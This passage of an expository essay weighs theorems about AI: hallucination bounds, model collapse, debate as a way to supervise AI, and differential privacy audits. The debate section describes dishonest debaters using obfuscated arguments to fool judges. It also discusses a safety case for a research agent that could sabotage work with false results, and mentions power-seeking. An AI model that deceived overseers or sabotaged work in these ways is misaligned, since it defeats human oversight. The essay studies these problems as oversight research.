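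A well-trained base model should have a small c, because if c were large, the model could lower its pretraining loss simply by rescaling some probabilities. Post-training has other objectives, so it can leave c large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that uses a database and a calculator to answer a fixed set of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else.

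The inequality leaves open how often a model will misclassify responses. For arbitrary facts, a second theorem fills this gap:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − c

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that give the only answer to their prompt. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples about birthdays, with s = 0.2, the bound is about 18%. The 2023 bound would be vacuous here, because the term 3r/δ alone is 0.82 when there are 364 wrong dates for each right one and δ = 0.01.

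The theorem deserves considerable weight as an explanation of why a base model invents birthdays even if its training data is perfect, especially since measurements show that base models are often well calibrated. It deserves much less weight as a prediction about the assistants people use, because post-training can break the theorem's assumption that the model is calibrated.

### A truth chosen to contradict the model

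In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used the theory of computation to reach a stronger conclusion. They treat a language model as a program that always produces an output, and the truth as a computable function f with exactly one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if its output differs from f on at least one input no matter how long it trains.

The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists every state a model can pass through in training and every possible input. It then defines f so that its answer to the first input differs from the first state's answer, its answer to the second input differs from the second state's, and so on. Every state is therefore wrong about at least one input. With a slightly different f, every state is wrong about infinitely many inputs.

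The weakness is that Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers after the model is fixed. For any printed list of birthdays, we can imagine a population for which every entry is wrong, but the list may still be right about real people. Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. That would follow only if people asked some questions that the model must get wrong.

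One concrete example in proofs about hallucination is the task of listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ strings, far too many for any existing model to write out. No person could do it either, and few users would call the model's failure a hallucination.

Even infinitely many errors can be rare in practice. Prompts have no maximum length, so a model could be wrong about every prompt of more than a million words and hardly anyone would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction in reply to the computability argument.

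| Result | What counts as a hallucination | Status of "I don't know" | A way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | A false statement of an arbitrary fact | Not part of the model | Repeat only facts from training |
| Kalai and colleagues | A plausible response with at least one falsehood | Valid | Say it more often than the training text does |
| Xu and colleagues | Any output that differs from the one correct output | Wrong in the formal definition, but allowed in the discussion | Get information from outside the training examples |

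In their discussion, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they maintain that a model that answers any unseen question will be wrong in at least one formal world. But a calculator that gives 11 for 3 + 8 and declines all other questions is wrong only in a world where 3 + 8 is something else. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that consult an external database.

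These limits matter because other authors cite the theorem to support practical advice. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes hallucination as an innate limitation and infers that developers should aim to reduce and manage it rather than eliminate it. That may be a sensible aim, but measured error rates are much better evidence for it than a truth function built to contradict the model.

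### Measured errors

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) collected about 150,000 responses from 14 language models in nine domains, including programming and scientific citations. They split the responses into separate claims and checked each one automatically. Even the best models made many false claims, up to 86% of the total in some domains.

They also sorted errors by likely cause: the model reproduced its training data incorrectly, the training data was wrong, or the model made something up. The 2023 theorem assumes perfect data and concerns facts absent from the training data, so it doesn't cover the first two causes. High error rates are therefore not evidence for the bound. A proper test would also need each model's calibration and the share of facts that appeared only once in its training data.

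Some errors disappear when models improve. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably, so the error was avoidable.

A binary definition also leaves out how bad an error is. A biography with one wrong date among 50 claims counts the same as an entirely invented one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues for graded measures instead.

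### Advice about scoring tests

Kalai and colleagues also recommend changing how tests score guesses. Most tests, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

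Under the usual scoring, a model that is 60% sure of its answer earns 0.6 points on average by guessing. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), so a guess earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know.

This arithmetic is correct, but it has nothing to do with the lower bounds, which concern base models. The advice depends on the empirical claim that developers optimize models for such tests strongly enough to keep the models guessing. The claim is plausible, and it can be tested by post-training two copies of a base model in ways that differ only in whether wrong answers lose points. The comparison should include how often each copy declines questions it could have answered correctly, since a model can avoid all hallucinations by declining every question.

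### Training only on the newest model's output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied repeated sampling in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They start with M numbers drawn from some distribution and repeatedly replace them with M new numbers drawn from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the old ones. They proved that the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. They call the process inevitable.

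Each generation loses information because its sample is finite. A word that makes up one in M words of the data has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample of M words. Once it is absent, it can't return. Rare words and unusual cases, the "tails" of the distribution, therefore tend to disappear first.

The theorem gives no timescale, and the process can be very slow. In the bell-curve example, with M samples per generation, the expected squared error of the mean grows by 1/M of the original variance each generation. With 1,000 samples, the typical error takes 1,000 generations to reach one standard deviation. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the spread shrinks to zero over roughly M generations, and that the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it originally appeared.

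Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance got only slightly worse. Their own experiment therefore suggested that the degradation depends on discarding the original data.

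The article originally misprinted this assumption. Its notation lets each dataset mix the newest model's output, the previous generation's data and the original data. As printed, the theorem used only the previous generation's data, so the distribution would never change. Eight months later, *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) changed this to only the newest model's output. The misprint doesn't affect the proof, but it was in the line readers most need to check.

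### Keeping the earlier data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, changed that assumption. In their linear model, each generation fits d weights to T examples with noise of variance σ², then produces labels, with fresh noise, for the next generation. Earlier theorists had proved that if the new data replaces the old, the expected test error after n generations is

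σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

If each generation instead trains on all the data so far, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum approaches π²/6, about 1.645, so the error never exceeds 1.645 times that of the first model. The terms are squared because generation i contributes only 1/i of the training data, so its noise shifts the weights 1/i as far and adds 1/i² to the squared error.

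They also discuss an intermediate case in which each generation discards all earlier data but draws a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would be. The terms are then 1/i instead of 1/i². The table gives errors as multiples of the first model's.

| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest output only, same amount each time | 10 | 100 | Grows without limit |
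| Newest output only, growing amount | 2.93 | 5.19 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| All data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.645 |

With d = 10, T = 111 and σ² = 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After ten generations, the error is 1.0 under replacement and 0.155 under accumulation. Ten times as much real data would have reduced the error to about 0.009. Accumulation therefore prevents runaway error in this setting, but adding the nine synthetic datasets still produces a larger error than using the original data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes a similar criticism of accumulation.

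The linear model has more examples than weights, whereas modern networks are typically overparameterized, so much of the argument depends on experiments. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. Loss rose when each model's output replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original "real" stories, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping the first dataset, not of keeping human writing. With image models trained on faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

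### Conflicting definitions of collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a regression setting, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. This seems to contradict the accumulation theorem, but both results can hold because the two papers define collapse differently. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues call it collapse when error stops falling, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that grows without limit.

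A floor on error can also be very low. If 1% of measurements are 10 units too high and the rest are accurate, the average is 0.1 units too high however many measurements there are. A proof that a floor exists doesn't show whether the error is large enough to matter for a particular use.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped increasing. At the end of 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still noted that the field had no general definition.

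Schaeffer and colleagues argue that real pretraining looks much more like accumulation than replacement. Existing web data remains available after a model is trained, and leading developers already have copies of text from before chatbots. Datasets have also grown, with Meta training its first three Llama generations on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit, but they do expect models to lose some rare data, which could particularly harm minority groups.

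Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this assessment isn't neutral, but the case against pure replacement is strong. The case for pure accumulation is weaker because developers usually train on a selection of the available text. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had proved a result for that kind of training. Test loss did appear to stabilize in experiments.

Later theorems show that keeping old data doesn't always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a standard fitting method avoids collapse when old data is kept, even as the share of real data approaches zero, if certain regularity conditions hold and the samples are large enough. It also constructs artificial cases that violate those conditions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

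*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. In such a network, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes from a stable source. The order of training can also matter. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), mixing real and synthetic data leaves a permanent floor on error, while a two-stage procedure removes it.

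The type of synthetic data matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a large experimental study, found that most of the benefits came from synthetic text that rephrases existing documents. Textbook-style text written from scratch often hurt performance, even when mixed with plenty of natural text. This is better evidence about current pretraining than the linear theorems, which represent all flaws in synthetic data as noise. But the study covers only one round of training on synthetic data, so it can't show what happens over repeated rounds.

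### Finding the assumption that reverses the conclusion

A reader who sees a claim that something is inevitable should look for the assumption that would reverse the conclusion if it were changed, then ask whether it holds in practice. In Shumailov and colleagues' theorem, that assumption is that each generation discards all earlier data. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that leading developers will do this, and was already 50% sure that doing it repeatedly would ruin a model. By the rule for weighing idealizations, the proof adds only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the reader's confidence that those developers' models will collapse this way.

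Whether the theorem's assumption holds can differ between developers. A small company that repeatedly fine-tunes a model only on the model's own latest output satisfies the assumption. The theorem is a serious warning for that company, but the company would still need experiments to find out how many rounds of fine-tuning are safe.

The assumption to check in the hallucination bounds is calibration, which the usual pretraining loss encourages and post-training can remove. Developers control whether a model stays calibrated, just as they control whether to keep old data, so the hallucination and model collapse results are both more useful as design advice than as forecasts. The advice has a drawback in each case. A model that says "I don't know" more often will sometimes withhold a correct answer, and a developer that keeps its old data still has to find new text about more recent events.

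Xu and colleagues' theorem gives developers less to act on because it assumes that the truth can be any computable function, and changing a model's training doesn't affect whether that assumption holds. Without the assumption, the conclusion reverses. To show that hallucination is unavoidable in a medical assistant, for example, someone would have to identify medical questions that the assistant can neither answer correctly nor decline.

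## Proofs about debate as a way to supervise AI

Theorems about debate concern a proposed safeguard, unlike those about hallucination and model collapse, which concern harms. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of their outputs, which stops working when people can't tell whether an output is right. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still pick the right answer.

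### What perfect debaters could prove

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) studied this idea with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n². For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A problem is in NP if a polynomial-time judge can check a proposed solution, however hard it was to find. PSPACE contains every problem an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

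Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. They proved that for every problem in PSPACE, some such judge reaches the right answer if both debaters play optimally. Without an opposing debater, the judge can handle only problems in NP, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class.

Suppose, for example, that a debater called Alice says there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18. She must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 19. At least one count is therefore wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and they continue until only one number is left.

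| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks whether 49 is prime, finds that it is 7 × 7, and declares Bob the winner. The judge needed only six additions and one check. For all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the judge would need 100 additions and one check. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to attack.

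*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) improves on the 2018 result by proving that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of queries the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of n.

The debaters need far more computation than the judge. Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵⁰ steps for 1,000-bit numbers. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and say that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question.

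### Flaws that neither side can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, many about physics problems. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions or shift the meaning of an ambiguous statement, and the researchers found rules that dealt with both tactics. But they had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a fatal flaw but neither can find it.

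Their simplest illustration uses a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But a debater who could say which one in every round could factor the number, and there is no known way to do that efficiently on an ordinary computer.

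People can build similar arguments about physics. A debater supports their answer with a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and would have an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so are nearly all the steps in an obfuscated one. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random will miss it 90% of the time.

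The 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find any flaw. These experiments showed that the assumption was a bad idealization for this purpose. Barnes and Christiano had never expected real debaters to have that much power, but they had hoped that clever shortcuts would serve instead. They came to think that a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. The experiments didn't contradict the theorem, and nobody had found a mistake in its proof, but readers should have given it considerably less weight as evidence.

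### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dropped the assumption that had failed and designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could check, the other points to a step that looks wrong, and people judge only that step. An honest opponent can find the flaw by reading because the whole argument is written out.

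Human judgements vary, so one version of debate treats each judgement as a probability. In the paper's example, a model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the opponent disputes this, raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

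Small errors in many such predictions could add up, so the theorem includes a stability condition:

change in the final answer's probability < K × largest change in any judgement's probability

With K = 5, for example, shifting every judgement's probability by up to 0.01 changes the final answer's probability by less than 0.05. The number of human judgements grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

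The introduction describes this kind of result as requiring only a "constant" number of judgements, but that constant can be very large. With K = 1, the protocol's formula gives 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one dispute. The constants in such proofs are rarely as small as they could be, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

The researchers also checked this theorem by computer in the proof language Lean, and advise readers to trust the constants in that version over those in the text. The check removes nearly all doubt about the proof, but it doesn't test the assumptions that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately and can write out the full argument.

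*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument that a person can check may be far too long to write out, even if the AI's own reasoning is short. If the AI needs a million steps and the human version needs the square of that, the human version has a trillion steps. The debaters would then have to break the argument into smaller claims and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscation possible again.

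### Betting on probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until human judgement settles the last one.

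Suppose Alice's conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, but one is false and nobody knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She can't expect to profit by betting because she doesn't know which subclaim is false, and Bob has rejected her conclusion without knowing either.

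Bob might try the same tactic against an honest argument. To guarantee that an honest Alice wins, the theorem therefore requires that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is ρ-stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. When all ten subclaims must be true, ρ is 10, because ten 10% chances of error can add up to certain failure if no two errors occur together. The paper's example of a more stable claim is that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4.

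Training gets much harder as ρ rises. With d rounds, getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

An honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average even if her argument is unstable. So if stability fails, the protocol rejects some true conclusions but doesn't reward false ones. In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and a judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both. The criticism is fair, because the paper's title includes "avoiding obfuscation". The theorem does make the problem more precise, because researchers can now ask which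 true claims have stable arguments.

Bob's computing needs are modest only if Alice uses few subclaims per round. If she uses q, the bound includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs him with a form of gradient descent that, as the paper points out, nobody can run because each step requires the true answers. A developer would have to train Bob some other way, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the result would be as good.

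The main theorem in the first version, from June 2025, was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. Doubts about a proof usually matter less than doubts about its assumptions, but they can matter too when the proof is new and intricate.

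### What the experiments measured

Most debate experiments test whether debate makes a judge more accurate. Irving and colleagues used as the judge an image classifier trained to recognize handwritten digits from four or six pixels. Two players, one honest and one lying, saw the whole digit, stated their labels and took turns revealing pixels to the classifier. An image counted as a success only if the honest player could beat all nine possible lies.

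In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the debate, including quotations from the story, but not the story itself. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what judges believed before the debate, so that what they already knew wouldn't count as a benefit of debating.

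| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 4 pixels | Image classifier | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| Irving and colleagues, 6 pixels | Image classifier | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, one setting | GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
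| *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, one setting | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |

The last two results, for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, are only weak evidence. If debate had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur with probability 0.044 for GPT-5.2 and 0.068 for Claude Sonnet 4 (the p-values). The paper also tested several settings, which makes it more likely that at least one would give a low p-value by chance.

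In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had read a text that the judges hadn't. On other tasks, results were mixed when debate was compared with judges answering on their own.

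This suggests that debate helped largely by giving judges information they lacked. In the 2018 theorem, the judge sees the whole question and lacks only computing power. Debate works there by narrowing a long computation to one step. A question about a short story involves no such computation, and debaters can usually find the passage that exposes a false answer, so there is little room for obfuscation. The experiments are good evidence that debate can be useful, but they hardly test the theorem's mechanism.

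Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is their most relevant finding because the theorem concerns perfect debaters, and it would have been a bad sign if better debaters had misled judges more often. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive by sampling several arguments at each turn and keeping the one that a judge model rated most persuasive, not by training them. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller.

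In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. They call the failure structural, not just a matter of scale. But they used models of only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and in the main setup they updated the prover at most about 20 times (every fifth iteration for up to 100 iterations). They also didn't measure obfuscation. The experiment illustrates that training may not reach an equilibrium that exists in theory, but it is very weak evidence about whether larger models would reach it.

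In the discussion with Barnes, Irving said that experiments since the human debates had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted future experiments to require very reliable answers, not just a statistically significant improvement. Reliability matters because a judge who is right 88% of the time rewards the wrong debater in 12% of debates, and training could teach debaters to seek out those cases.

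A direct test would be to plant one flaw in each argument, vary the arguments' length, and tell the honest debater where the flaw is in half of the debates. It would support the theorists' account of obfuscation if longer arguments fooled the judge more often, but only when the honest debater didn't know where the flaw was. Repeating the test with the 2025 protocol's probabilities and bets would show whether the protocol helps and how many honest arguments it rejects.

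### One premise in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it lists its assumptions and evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The case rests on four claims, and debate theorems mainly support the second.

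| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Training has explored enough strategies and converged |
| An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest | Debate theorems and reliable human judges |
| The agent stays honest once deployed | Training continues during deployment |
| The deployment can tolerate some errors | Errors are spread out, and no single one is disastrous |

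*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also notes that the link from debate to honesty depends on further assumptions about training and deployment, and that even an honest debater might disclose information it shouldn't.

The fourth claim is necessary because the theorems allow some mistakes. Under the 2025 theorem's conditions, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. If ε is 0.002, up to 1% of her answers may be wrong, or 100 in 10,000 research tasks. The theorem allows these errors to be scattered at random, in which case later work may catch most of them, but it also allows them all to fall in tests of whether the next model is safe, where they could be disastrous.

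Suppose a reader gives the four claims probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is about 0.20. If a new theorem raises the second probability from 0.5 to 0.7, that chance rises to 0.27, and even certainty about the second claim would raise it only to 0.39. The agent might still be safe if the argument fails, but the argument would then give no reason to believe that it is.

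Developers can enforce the conditions of some guarantees, such as the noise that differential privacy requires, but they can only look for evidence that training has converged. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether Alice's average reward is high enough. This check helps only if Bob is a good estimator, since a dishonest Alice could also earn a high reward if Bob estimates badly.

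### Proofs about systems that nobody can test

The best argument for safety theorems is that they could cover systems that don't exist yet. Nobody can run experiments on such a system, and once it exists, testing whether it would cause a catastrophe may be too dangerous. Results from today's models may not carry over to it. A theorem applies to any system that meets its assumptions, including one far more capable than today's or in a situation unlike its training. For example, the 2025 debate theorem states Bob's computing power relative to Alice's, so it still applies when both become more capable.

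Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2018 debate paper, distrusts predictions about AI derived from first principles. He considers power-seeking a real risk, but says people who argue that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity mistake a vague conceptual argument with hidden assumptions for a definitive proof. One such assumption, he says, is that a model will pursue a single narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex. After more than a decade of working with AI systems, he thinks people who don't build them underestimate how often neat stories turn out to be wrong. How models generalize from millions of training environments has repeatedly surprised researchers.

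Amodei's critics reply that the behaviour of today's weak systems is poor evidence about far more powerful ones, and that reasoning about incentives works well in economics, biology and computer security. His defenders answer that an agent can recognize an incentive without acting on it. A programming agent might understand that seizing more computers would help it finish its task, and still only write the code because training shaped it to do that.

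The history of debate gives some support to both views. The 2018 theorem made debate look more powerful than it was for realistic debaters, and people debating physics questions exposed the problem. But the weak assumption was explicit in the theorem and could be tested without a superhuman AI, and Barnes and Christiano note that Irving and others had raised the general worry years before.

A safety theorem about a future system has the form "if condition X holds, the system is safe." It is useful only if people can be more confident of X than they already were of the system's safety. One defender of theorems said he would be comfortable switching on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture was true. The conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is unproven, but the evidence for it is strong enough to be reassuring. For debate, X includes the conditions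 that arguments are stable, judges are reliable and training succeeds, and the evidence for these is much weaker.

Researchers can start testing stability on existing models. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety-case sketch, suggests a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot. The debaters would have to rely on what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence they could offer. If honest debaters found stable arguments for such questions more often as models improved, the 2025 theorem would deserve more weight for future models.

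## Differential privacy and certified robustness

In differential privacy and certified robustness, unlike in debate, the algorithm itself makes most of a theorem's assumptions true. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example, and certified robustness limits how much a small change to an input can affect a classifier's answer. The main proofs hold for any network and any data, so doubts about a result have to rest on other grounds.

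### What an observer can infer

Language models can memorize training text and repeat it word for word, including personal details. Differential privacy compares training on two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra example. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set A of possible trained models,

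P(M(D) is in A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in A) + δ

A small ε means that adding one example can hardly change the probability of any result. δ is a further change in probability that the guarantee allows, often far below one in a million.

Now take an observer who wants to know whether a certain person's record was in the training data. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, give the consequence as

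(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate < e^ε

The true positive rate is how often the observer says "yes" when the record was present, and the false positive rate is how often they say "yes" when it was absent. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an observer with a 1% false positive rate can have a true positive rate of at most about 7.4%. An observer who started out 50% sure that the record was present can become at most 88% sure, and one who started at 1% can reach only about 7%.

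Larger values of ε protect much less. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, note that private training on CIFAR-10 needed an ε of about 8 to exceed 80% accuracy. For ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so the observer who started at 50% could become 99.97% sure.

### Clipping and noise

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) describes DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for training with differential privacy. At each step it picks a random batch and computes a separate gradient for each example. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise in proportion to C. A separate calculation, called the accountant, tracks the total privacy loss over all steps.

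One extra example can shift the sum of clipped gradients by at most the clipping threshold C, however strange the example is and whatever the network computes. The noise added to the sum makes a shift of that size hard to detect. The proved ε therefore depends on the noise level, the sampling rate and the number of steps, all of which the developer sets. The guarantee holds for a network of any width, whether or not training converges. It also covers any later use of the model that doesn't go back to the training data, such as generating text.

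Google used DP-SGD to train a language model with 1 billion parameters from scratch. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61 × C, less than the largest possible effect of one example, so the guarantee relies heavily on random sampling. The 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, and a typical batch contained about 518,000 of them. Each sequence therefore had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch.

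Developers more often shuffle the data and work through it in order than sample it at random. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves that with one shuffled pass and a worst-case observer, DP-SGD can't provide both strong privacy and a very useful model. Someone who shuffles the data but quotes an ε calculated for random sampling is citing a guarantee whose assumptions their training doesn't meet.

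The VaultGemma team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. But training with differential privacy made the model less capable. It scored 11% on the TriviaQA benchmark, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size, and the team describes it as about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier.

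The guarantee also protects only one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. By the simplest rule for repeated examples, the ε for seven copies together is 7 × 2 = 14. Since e^14 is over a million, that rules out almost nothing. The real leakage may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that it is. The same problem affects someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages, because they want the address protected across all of them.

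### An audit that found a bug

A privacy audit uses the same inequality in reverse. The auditor trains models with and without a planted example, called a canary, and tries to tell the two groups apart. The success rate gives a lower limit on the real ε, while the proof gives an upper limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the proof, the code or the audit contains a mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues audited the open-source code for Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its developers claimed 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with an ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the previous state of the art. The auditors mislabeled one digit and added a checkerboard pattern in the corner of the image. They trained 100,000 models with this altered image, the canary, and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a model had been trained on the canary if its loss on that image was below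 a fixed threshold.

They correctly identified 4,922 of the models that had seen the canary and wrongly accused 174 of those that hadn't. After a generous allowance for chance, the true positive rate was at least 4.491% and the false positive rate at most 0.274%. With the claimed δ of 0.00001, this gives

ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.796

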